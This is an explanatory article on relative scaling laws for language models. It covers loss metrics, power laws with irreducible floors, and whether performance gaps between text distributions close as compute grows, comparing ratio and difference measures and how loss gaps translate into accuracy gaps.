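# Relative scaling: whether performance gaps between data distributions close or widen as language models grow

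## Scaling laws, loss and test distributions

Scaling laws for language models are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the computing power used to train it. Since about 2020 researchers have used them to plan large training runs from the results of small ones. The curves usually describe the average error over a mixed collection of test text, which can fall steadily even while a model improves much faster on legal English than on, say, Nigerian English. Relative scaling is the study of how the difference in error between two such kinds of text changes as models grow.

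### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Training compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a passage, then slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights (its parameters) to make that token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training, a later stage that uses example answers, ratings of answers or tasks whose solutions a program can check. The scaling laws below concern base models, whose training directly optimizes the quantity that the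 curves describe.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a test text. Each token contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the loss is the average over all tokens, so lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, a token given a probability of one half contributes 1 bit, one quarter contributes 2 bits, and one in a thousand contributes about 10. Most papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

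Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale, as e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 7 corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports perplexities of 7.75 for Gopher and 7.16 for Chinchilla, two DeepMind models, on a set of Wikipedia articles. These correspond to losses of about 2.05 and 1.97 nats.

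Loss per token has an awkward property. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess, so two models with different tokenizers are not comparable token by token. The usual remedy is to divide the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

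If a token covers four bytes on average, a loss of 2 nats per token comes to 0.72 bits per byte.

Bits per byte does not fully remove the effect of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A neutral measure would rate these models equal because they have learned nothing, yet on English web text bits per byte was lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Among trained models with different tokenizers, lower bits per byte correlated only weakly with better benchmark scores; the strongest correlation was −0.30, on mathematical word problems. Both results concern comparisons across tokenizers. If all the models in a scaling study share one tokenizer, the number of tokens per byte is constant for any given text, so converting to bits per byte rescales the loss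 without changing its trend.

Comparing a model's loss on different kinds of text is harder than comparing models on the same text. One Chinchilla model needs 0.337 bits per byte for computer code from GitHub, 0.476 for court opinions, 0.667 for web pages and 1.026 for chat logs. Code is more repetitive than chat, so these figures don't show that the model is three times worse at chat than at code. Bytes per character also vary by writing system. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) points out that in UTF-8, the standard encoding, a character takes about one byte in English, two in Arabic and three in Hindi or Chinese. File preparation can matter too. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that a model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that covers overlapping material. A gap at a single scale therefore reflects both the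 model's shortcomings and properties of the text.

### Power laws and the floor beneath them

Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs to train.

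Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities, as long as the other two did not hold it back. For compute the law is

E(C) = αC^(−β)

where E is the loss, α sets its level and the exponent β sets how fast it falls. On axes that are logarithmic in both directions this is a straight line with slope −β. Kaplan and colleagues put β at about 0.05 for compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so a loss of 3.00 becomes 2.67, and after another tenfold increase 2.38. That is 11% per tenfold step. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, which is why a small difference between two exponents, hardly visible over one step, can add up to a good deal over several.

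This law cannot hold for ever, since it heads towards zero and text is partly unpredictable. No reader, however good, can be certain which name a novelist will give to the next character. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, accordingly added a constant:

E(C) = E∞ + αC^(−β)

They called E∞ the irreducible loss and the second term the reducible loss. If an infinitely large model with infinite data would learn the true probabilities exactly, then E∞ is the entropy of the text, or its inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. E∞ then depends only on the data, so each kind of data has its own value. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could fit E∞ for images, video and mathematics problems, but had no meaningful estimate for natural language.

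Hoffmann and colleagues offered one two years later. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

in nats per token. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, the third the penalty for a limited amount of training. For 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens the formula gives a loss of 2.87, of which 1.18 is reducible. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens and some 30,000 times the compute, it gives 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. So the total falls by a third and the reducible part by nearly four fifths. Anyone who fits a plain power law to the total will find a small exponent that shrinks further as the floor comes closer, while the exponent of the reducible part stays at about 0.15 all the way.

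The floor of 1.69 is an extrapolation from the fitted curve, and nobody has observed it as a limit on that data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models and warns against reading them as universal theorems. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature at high compute that their formula leaves out. Over a short range of compute, curves with and without a floor can fit about equally well but diverge at higher compute.

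### Three ways to grow a model

Compute is roughly proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer can scale up in three ways. The first is to enlarge the network without adding text. The middle term in the formula above then shrinks while the last stays fixed, and the loss levels off well above the floor. The second is to train the same network on more text, which shrinks the last term but leaves the middle one fixed, so the loss again levels off well above the floor. The third is to increase both in the proportion that gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. A model built this way is called compute-optimal.

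To find the proportion, Hoffmann and colleagues used, among other methods, what has become known as an IsoFLOP sweep ("iso" for equal). They fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes on it, giving the small ones a lot of text and the large ones little, so that every run cost the same. Their own formula shows what happens at a budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula (nats per token) |
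|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 2.62 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 2.70 |

At a fixed compute budget, the smallest of these models has too little capacity and the largest is trained on too few tokens. Loss is lowest at a size in between, which can be estimated by fitting a parabola to the losses plotted against model size. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this for nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, then fitted a line through the nine best sizes to see how the optimum changes with budget. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, each by a factor of about three for a tenfold increase in budget. Their optimum works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

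Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the training schedule. The earlier study had used one schedule, set for long runs, for all its models, which made the results of short runs worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own recommendation by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

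The sweep fits a parabola to a loss curve that is not exactly parabolic. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this approximation misplaces the optimum when parameters and data have different exponents or when the sampled sizes are off-centre. Applied to published data from Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, the method overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%. This wasted only 6.5% of the compute budget, because the curve is shallow near its minimum and a misplaced optimum adds little loss.

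Developers often train smaller models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. This practice is called over-training. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. When models grew at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the reducible loss fell with nearly the same exponent whatever the ratio was, although over-training shifted the scaling curve. This result concerns the loss on one general collection of web text. It does not settle whether two kinds of text respond alike when only the parameters or only the data grow, so a study of gaps has to state whether it varied parameters, data, or both at a fixed ratio.

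### What an average leaves out

A test distribution is the kind of text or task researchers evaluate a model on, such as law questions, Python code or newspaper English from Singapore. The familiar scaling curves come from test sets that mix many distributions.

Suppose that four fifths of a test set comes from group A and one fifth from group B, and that the loss starts at 2.50 for A and 3.00 for B. In the first case below, A improves with an exponent of 0.06 and B with 0.02. In the second, B has the 0.06 and A has 0.047. (The numbers are invented, and the floor is left out.)

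| Compute (FLOPs) | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 1: average | Case 2: A | Case 2: B | Case 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 10^19 | 2.18 | 2.86 | 2.31 | 2.24 | 2.61 | 2.32 |
| 10^20 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.28 | 2.07 |
| 10^21 | 1.65 | 2.61 | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 1.84 |

The averages agree to within 0.01 at every step. Both fall by about 11% per tenfold increase in compute, consistent with a power law with an exponent of 0.05, and neither has a kink that might prompt a closer look. But the gap between the groups nearly doubles in the first case, from 0.50 to 0.96, and shrinks to 0.18 in the second. Scaling does not make the model worse for either group, but group B benefits much less from it in the first case.

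Real models do improve unevenly. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, bits per byte fell on all 19 kinds of text for which Hoffmann and colleagues give figures, but the drop was 2.7% on mathematics problems and 16% on old books from Project Gutenberg. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models divide the same compute differently between model size and training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may contain some of the test text.

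Diaz and Madaio (2023) argued in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that aggregate scaling laws can hide systematic under-performance for particular communities. They also doubted that one metric can represent quality for everyone, since communities may want different things from a model. Their argument is conceptual and draws on earlier literature, and the paper has no scaling curves for separate groups. Magnusson and colleagues built a benchmark that can be used to measure such curves. It splits English text and code into 546 domains, including individual Reddit forums, programming languages, and tweets in African-American and White-aligned English. More parameters or more training text improved performance on nearly all of the domains. But when models were trained only on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, their perplexity on some domains did not improve consistently during training.

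Both cases in the table are compatible with improvement nearly everywhere. Telling them apart requires a separate curve for each distribution, over a wide range of compute, from models that differ in little else. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) set out to provide these curves in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. The question is whether scale equalises performance across distributions, preserves the gaps between them, or widens them.

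## How to measure whether a gap closes

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) distinguishes the claim that scaling lowers the loss from the claim that scaling closes the gap between general models that work through language and specialised models whose architecture suits one kind of problem. Its search of the scaling literature found no controlled study that scaled both kinds of model together and measured the gap between them. Measuring whether the gap between two test distributions closes likewise requires plotting the gap itself against model size.

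### Dividing one power law by another

Held and colleagues derive this curve from two ordinary scaling laws, one for a baseline distribution (say, American English) and one for a comparison distribution, which they call the treatment. Both are pure power laws, without a floor:

E_base(C) = α_base C^(−β_base)

E_comp(C) = α_comp C^(−β_comp)

The relative gap G is the comparison loss divided by the baseline loss. Dividing by C^(−β_base) is the same as multiplying by C^(β_base), so

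G(C) = (α_comp / α_base) × C^(β_base − β_comp) = γC^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial disparity, and the relative exponent Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. The ratio of two power laws is also a power law, so taking logarithms gives log G = log γ + Δβ log C, a straight line with slope Δβ.

Strictly, γ is the ratio at C = 1, and no model exists at a budget of one FLOP. Measuring compute in multiples of the smallest budget makes γ the disparity at the start of the experiment and does not change Δβ.

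Whether the gap closes depends on both the sign of Δβ and which distribution starts with the higher loss. If the comparison distribution starts higher, G is above 1. A negative Δβ then means that its loss falls faster, so the ratio moves towards 1. If Δβ is zero, both losses shrink by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute, and the ratio stays the same. If Δβ is positive, the ratio grows. When the comparison distribution starts with the lower loss, a negative Δβ widens the gap and a positive one narrows it.

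With group A as the baseline, Δβ in the first invented case from the previous section is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and the ratio rises from 1.20 to 1.58 over three tenfold increases in compute. In the second case, Δβ is 0.047 − 0.06 = −0.013, and the ratio falls from 1.20 to about 1.1. Real values of Δβ can be much smaller. For small values, 2.3 × Δβ is roughly the proportional change in the ratio per tenfold increase in compute. The relative gaps between varieties of English change by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase, which corresponds to a Δβ of at most about 0.004 in either direction.

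The paper's plots show the gap as a negative percentage, so a ratio of 1.05 appears as −5%. A rising line means the gap is narrowing, even though Δβ is negative in that case.

Dividing one loss by the other also removes some noise. Both losses come from the same trained model, so if poor tuning raises both by 2%, the ratio doesn't change. An error that affects one distribution more than the other does not cancel.

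A similarly named paper from the same month, *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses "relative" to mean the rank of the correct next token among a model's candidates, not a gap between distributions. It measures how often the correct token is among the k most probable. Across 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of this frequency fell as a power of model size for k between 1 and 100, but the pattern broke down when k approached the vocabulary size.

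### The 255 models

To estimate relative exponents, Held and colleagues trained 255 transformer language models, 85 on each of three text collections. CommonPile contains public-domain and openly licensed text, while DCLM Baseline and Nemotron-CC contain filtered web pages. If a gap narrows whichever collection the models are trained on, a quirk of one collection is unlikely to be the cause.

Each set of 85 models is an IsoFLOP sweep over seven budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, with about a dozen models per budget. The scaling lines describe the compute-optimal models, so each line is based on seven budgets, regardless of how many models were trained at each one.

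The models follow one recipe, in which width (the length of the internal vector that represents each token) runs from 512 to 4,096 and determines the number of layers by a fixed rule. The batch size, or the amount of text processed before each adjustment of the weights, grows with the token budget so that most runs take around 65,000 steps. The learning rate, or the size of each adjustment, decreases with width and increases with batch size. Each model has its own complete training run, with a schedule fitted to its length, which avoids the scheduling fault that Hoffmann and colleagues found in the work of Kaplan and colleagues.

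Learning rates of 0.01 or more caused sudden jumps in the loss, so the recipe switches to smaller batches and more steps whenever its rule would set a rate that high. Held and colleagues concede that these runs are probably not well tuned. They are mostly small models trained on a lot of text, so they should lie away from the compute-optimal point anyway.

With slopes this small, noise can easily produce the wrong sign, so Held and colleagues interpret a slope only if a bootstrap test finds its sign significant at p < 0.05. A bootstrap resamples the observations with replacement many times and refits the slope to each new sample. If the sign hardly ever flips, scatter in the data is unlikely to explain it.

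The test accounts for scatter around the fitted line, but it assumes that the line has the right form. A slope that fails the test doesn't show that the gap persists, because seven budgets may be too few to detect a slow change. About one in twenty truly flat comparisons will pass at this threshold by chance, which matters when a study makes dozens of comparisons. Agreement across the three corpora is stronger evidence than any single p-value.

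The largest compute budget in the suite is tiny by the standards of commercial models. Chinchilla, from 2022, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, some 6,000 times as much. Figures for later models are rougher. A LessWrong post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, suggests that the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, might perform like a compute-optimal model pretrained with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, 600,000 times the suite's maximum. This is one writer's guess about equivalent performance rather than a record of compute used, and current frontier runs are probably larger still. Even if the guess is ten times too high, the suite spans only two orders of magnitude and stops nearly five short of that model.

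The paper is a preprint dated 28 October 2025, and its host server lists no later version and no journal or conference publication. However, Held and colleagues have released all the trained models, so other researchers can fit a different formula to them without repeating the training.

### Difference or ratio

Whether a gap counts as closing can depend on whether we subtract the losses or divide them. In the following example, a small model has a loss of 2.00 on the baseline and 2.20 on the comparison. A much larger model halves the baseline loss, and the other rows show three possible values for its comparison loss.

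| | Baseline loss | Comparison loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Large model, equal exponents | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Large model, comparison slightly slower | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Large model, comparison much slower | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

If the losses on two distributions follow power laws with the same exponent, the difference between them halves when both losses halve, but their ratio stays constant. If the higher loss falls slightly more slowly than the lower one, the absolute gap shrinks while the relative gap grows. Two researchers could therefore report opposite trends from the same four losses, measured on two distributions at two model sizes.

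They cannot disagree in every situation. The difference equals E_base × (G − 1), and E_base falls with scale. If the ratio is above 1 and falling, both factors shrink and the difference must shrink too. Convergence in the ratio, which is what Held and colleagues report for academic subjects, therefore implies convergence in the difference. The reverse does not hold. For pure power laws the difference keeps shrinking as long as

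Δβ < β_base × (G − 1) / G

With a baseline exponent of 0.05 and a ratio of 1.10, the limit on the slope is about 0.0045, or 1% growth in the ratio per tenfold step. If the slope is positive but below that limit, the ratio grows while the difference shrinks. The slopes for the varieties of English that fall behind are about this size, so anyone who claims that scale widens those gaps has to say which measure they mean.

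One argument for ratios is that they separate two facts that a difference mixes together. Held and colleagues stress that γ measures how far apart two distributions start and Δβ measures how the gap changes with scale. An absolute gap can shrink just because every loss is shrinking, even if the ratio between the losses gets no closer to 1.

Ratios also make small differences visible. Held and colleagues trained models with five optimizers, the algorithms that turn errors into adjustments of the weights, and compared them on a single test distribution. The five curves are hard to tell apart on an ordinary scaling plot, but they separate when plotted relative to AdamW, a common default. Muon has the largest advantage at small scale, but that advantage then levels off, while two methods designed for stability gain steadily.

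The best argument for using ratios instead of differences may be that their trends don't depend on the units of loss. Multiplying either loss by a constant changes γ but not Δβ. The trend in a difference, however, can reverse when the units change. If the baseline loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 nats per token and the comparison loss falls from 2.2 to 1.8, the difference grows from 0.20 to 0.30. But if a token covers four bytes of baseline text and only three bytes of comparison text, the difference per byte falls from 0.233 to 0.225. The ratio rises by 9% in both units. Bytes per token and bytes per character vary between languages and writing systems, so a trend in differences can depend on the choice of unit.

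Researchers who study fair classifiers also have to choose between differences and ratios. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. In their example, a system that predicts reoffending wrongly flags 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as high-risk. The difference of one percentage point looks small, but the system wrongly flags Black people at twice the rate. They also asked five teams that had published work on fair classifiers why they had used differences, and all five answered that earlier papers had done so.

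Yeh and colleagues argue mathematically that, for a metric between 0 and 1, a small relative gap guarantees a small absolute gap, but not the reverse. The relative gap is the difference divided by the larger of the two values, and dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make the difference smaller. They also drew 1.5 million random settings for simple classifiers on two datasets. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could occur with a wide range of ratios. Accuracies stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, where the two measures were almost interchangeable.

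Only part of this carries over to language modelling. The guarantee fails when loss exceeds 1. For example, losses of 2.0 and 2.2 differ by 0.20, but their relative gap on this definition is only 0.09. The argument is also strongest for values close to zero, which the loss on natural text never reaches. For values in a narrow range far from zero, the theorems of Yeh and colleagues imply that the choice between absolute and relative gaps hardly matters. Between 0.5 and 0.7 bits per byte, for instance, a difference of 0.05 always corresponds to a relative gap between 7% and 9%. That variation is small enough to ignore when describing one model, but not when measuring a trend, because a drift of two percentage points may be the entire effect under study.

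The main objection to ratios of losses is that a loss is already a logarithm. In terms of perplexity,

perplexity_comp / perplexity_base = e^(E_comp − E_base)

and a constant *ratio* of perplexities is a constant *difference* in loss. In the table's row for equal exponents, the ratio of losses stays at 1.10 while the ratio of perplexities falls from 1.22 to 1.11. Someone who works with perplexities and prefers ratios on principle would report convergence where Δβ is exactly zero. Deciding to use ratios does not settle the matter until one has also decided which quantity to divide.

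Differences in loss also have a direct interpretation. If loss is 0.2 nats per token higher on the comparison text than on the baseline text, the typical correct token (by geometric mean) gets about 18% less probability. This describes the size of the shortfall better than a ratio of two logarithms does. A ratio is safer for comparisons across units and writing systems, but there's no general reason to prefer it when the texts are similar and use the same tokenizer. Yeh and colleagues advise those who use differences to report ratios as well.

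### When the floors differ

Ratios and differences both include the irreducible loss. The pure power law omits it, which can badly distort the relative exponent. For example, two distributions could have the same reducible loss, x^(−0.1), where x is compute in multiples of the smallest budget, but irreducible losses of 0.5 for the baseline and 0.7 for the comparison.

| Compute (x) | Baseline loss | Comparison loss | Difference | Ratio |
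|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| 10^2 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 10^4 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 10^8 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

At every scale, the model makes the same amount of avoidable error on both distributions. The difference comes entirely from the text and correctly stays constant, but the ratio rises from 1.13 towards 1.4. A pure power law fitted over the first two tenfold increases in scale, the range covered by the 255-model suite, has a Δβ of about +0.008. This slope is steeper than those for the varieties of English, and with little scatter it would easily pass the bootstrap test.

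On logarithmic axes, the slope of a curve with a floor is the exponent of its reducible part times the reducible share of the total loss. If s is that share, the relative exponent that a researcher measures over a short range is approximately

Δβ (measured) ≈ β_base × s_base − β_comp × s_comp

When two kinds of text have the same true scaling exponent, the less predictable one appears to improve more slowly because a larger part of its loss is irreducible.

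Floors can also produce apparent convergence. If both distributions have a floor of 0.5 and the reducible loss is 20% higher on the comparison at every scale, the ratio of total losses again starts at 1.13 but now falls towards 1, because the identical floors make up a growing share of both totals. The absolute gap vanishes in the limit, but the model's reducible loss on the comparison never improves relative to the baseline.

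One remedy is to subtract each floor and compare the reducible losses, but estimating the floors takes data. Laws with a floor are common, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives one as the traditional relation between loss and compute. Over two orders of magnitude, however, a high floor with a steep exponent can produce nearly the same curve as a low floor with a shallow exponent. Comparing two distributions would require fitting six parameters to losses at only seven budgets, and errors in the two floors would directly affect the estimated gap.

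Held and colleagues propose that relative exponents should guide research. Where a gap closes, using more compute is worthwhile, and where it remains or widens, developers need to intervene. But if a ratio widens because one kind of text is inherently less predictable, an intervention has no avoidable error to remove. Test sets that match topic and genre across groups reduce this risk, because the groups' unavoidable error is then likely to be more similar.

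### A line that does not stop at parity

The pure power law also has an awkward consequence for gaps that close. If Δβ is not zero, the ratio cannot settle at 1. It passes through and carries on. Let G₀ be the ratio at a budget C₀. Setting G₀ × (C/C₀)^(Δβ) equal to 1 and solving for compute gives the crossing point:

C/C₀ = G₀^(−1/Δβ)

If the ratio starts at 1.10 and Δβ = −0.02, it reaches 1 when compute has grown by a factor of 1.10^50, or about 117. After another factor of 117, the ratio is 0.91, and the baseline is behind by the same factor it started ahead by.

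A crossing may be real, because a text that is hard for small models can turn out more predictable for large ones than a text that starts out easier. In the 255-model suite, some varieties of English do overtake others. Two different texts also need not reach equal loss, because their floors may differ. But "convergence towards parity", the phrase that Held and colleagues use for academic subjects, describes a curve that flattens as the ratio nears 1, and their formula can't produce such a curve. The formula can describe the approach to 1 within the observed range, but it needs an extra term, such as a shared floor, to predict that the ratio will stay there.

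The predicted crossing point is very sensitive to the slope Δβ. Halving Δβ from −0.02 to −0.01 squares the factor by which compute must grow to reach the crossing, raising it from 117 to roughly 14,000. If an experiment could only place Δβ between −0.015 and −0.03, the factor would lie anywhere from 24 to 575. That range would pass the bootstrap test because both limits are clearly negative, but the compute needed for parity would remain very uncertain.

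Distributions also differ in how well they follow a power law. Held and colleagues fitted pure power laws to the loss on nine benchmarks, using an independent set of models called Gemstones. The fits accounted for between 84% and 92% of the variation on seven of them, but for 77% on WSC273 and only 49% on Winogrande, two sets of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. If either of the two fits being compared is poor, the relative exponent is uncertain too. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions more generally that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

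Within the suite's range, an error of 0.01 in Δβ changes the predicted ratio by less than 5% after two tenfold increases in compute. If the prediction is extended from 10^20 FLOPs to the 6 × 10^25 suggested for GPT-4o, the same error changes the ratio by about 14%, which is larger than the 10% gap in the example.

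## From a gap in loss to a gap in capability

A relative exponent describes how well models predict text, but people who use a model mostly care whether its answers are right. The gap in loss can narrow while the gap in accuracy grows, because the same difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in accuracy at one scale and almost none at another.

### Two steps from compute to accuracy

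Held and colleagues connect compute to accuracy in two steps, as the developers of Llama 3 did. They first fit a power law that predicts the loss on a benchmark's answers from compute, then fit a second curve that converts this loss into accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, the second curve is usually S-shaped (a sigmoid), because accuracy starts at the score for guessing and cannot rise above 100%. Held and colleagues fitted this curve for MMLU to their own models, including one with 8 billion parameters. They found that it also predicted the accuracy of OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, three model families they had left out of the fit.

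For a test with four options, the curve might be

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(4(L − 1.5)))

where L is the loss. A model with a very high loss can only guess and scores 25%. At a loss of 1.5 it scores 62.5%, halfway between guessing and perfection, and the factor of 4 sets how steeply accuracy changes around that point. The table applies this invented curve to a baseline and a comparison distribution at three stages of scaling.

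| Stage | Baseline loss | Comparison loss | Loss gap | Baseline accuracy | Comparison accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 2.50 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 26.3% | 25.5% | 0.8 |
| Medium models | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 62.5% | 55.1% | 7.4 |
| Large models | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.3 |

From the small models to the medium ones, the difference in loss falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and the ratio from 1.10 to 1.07, so the gap closes by both measures. Yet the accuracy gap grows nearly ninefold. A small accuracy gap is roughly the loss gap multiplied by the slope of the curve, and the slope is below 0.06 for the small models but 0.75 at the midpoint. The accuracy gap widens wherever the slope rises faster than the loss gap shrinks.

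The small models show a floor effect, because the test is so hard for them that a real difference in loss barely shows in their scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on hard reasoning tests, where small models and half-trained ones can have indistinguishable accuracies. Someone who tested only small models would report that the two groups fare equally well, and would later be surprised by a gap that already existed.

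The large models' accuracy gap is only 0.3 points because of a ceiling effect. Their error rate is still 22% higher on the comparison (1.64%) than on the baseline (1.35%). For the medium models it was 20% higher, so the relative gap in errors has not closed. A harder test might also produce a larger accuracy gap. If the midpoint of the curve were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the same two losses would give a gap of 3.7 points.

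An accuracy gap can thus rise and then fall while the loss gap shrinks throughout, so a study's findings will depend on which stage its models have reached. Held and colleagues prefer ratios of losses partly because a small absolute gap can matter a great deal to users of large models. The example supports their reasoning to the extent that a loss gap of 0.10 comes with a much larger accuracy gap than one of 0.25. But the ratio doesn't track accuracy either. It is 1.10 for both the small and the large models and lower for the medium models, where the accuracy gap is widest.

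The example also assumes that the same loss-to-accuracy curve applies to both distributions. Held and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of nine benchmarks, and the losses vary widely between them. Losses on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, are mostly above 10, while those on Winogrande stay below 1. If two groups of questions have different curves, they can have equal loss but different accuracy, and the group with the higher loss may even have the higher accuracy. Turning a relative scaling law into a claim about capability would therefore require fitting a separate curve for each distribution.

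### The effect of the question format

The loss on a multiple-choice question depends on the prompt and on which text the evaluator scores. Held and colleagues compared three formats on MMLU.

| Format | Are the options shown? | Scored text | Variation in loss explained by compute (R²) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes | The letter alone | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Continuation | No | The full answer | 0.68 | 57.7% |
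| Modified | Yes | The letter and the full answer | 0.61 | 81.3% |

The traditional format tests both whether a model favours the right answer and whether it can match that answer to its letter, and small models may fail only because they can't do the matching. The continuation format avoids letters, but a model may split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Asked which gas is most abundant in the atmosphere, it may divide its probability between "nitrogen", "N₂" and "it is nitrogen", although the evaluator gives credit for only one. The modified format shows the options, which reduces this competition between wordings, and scores the whole answer, which lets a signal appear at smaller scales. It gets most of the smoothness of the continuation format while losing less than one point of accuracy.

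The best accuracy differs by 24 points between the traditional and continuation formats, even though the models' weights are the same. A benchmark score therefore depends on elicitation, meaning how the evaluator gets an answer from the model, as well as on what the model has learned. Elicitation can distort gaps between subjects. If philosophy answers can be worded in more ways than arithmetic answers, hiding the options will make a model look worse at philosophy than it is, even when both subjects are tested in the same format.

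Held and colleagues chose the modified format because its loss scales fairly smoothly, after discarding a common format whose loss did not. That is a sensible way to choose a measure, but it makes the R² of 0.61 weak evidence that the underlying ability improves smoothly.

### How reliable the mapping is

The dispute over formats grew out of an earlier one about "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the researcher's choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

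Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at successive points in pretraining on MMLU and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). All three improved sharply only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

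Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified one reason that accuracy is harder to predict from compute than loss is. A model's accuracy depends on the probability of the correct option relative to the wrong ones, while the loss depends only on the probability of the correct option. If the correct option rises from 2% to 4% but a tempting wrong one rises from 1% to 5%, the loss improves and the answer goes from right to wrong. They tracked individual questions across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, only 40% passed the same threshold, and converting it to accuracy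 weakened the correlation further. An accuracy gap can therefore appear between two sets of questions with the same loss just because one has more tempting wrong answers.

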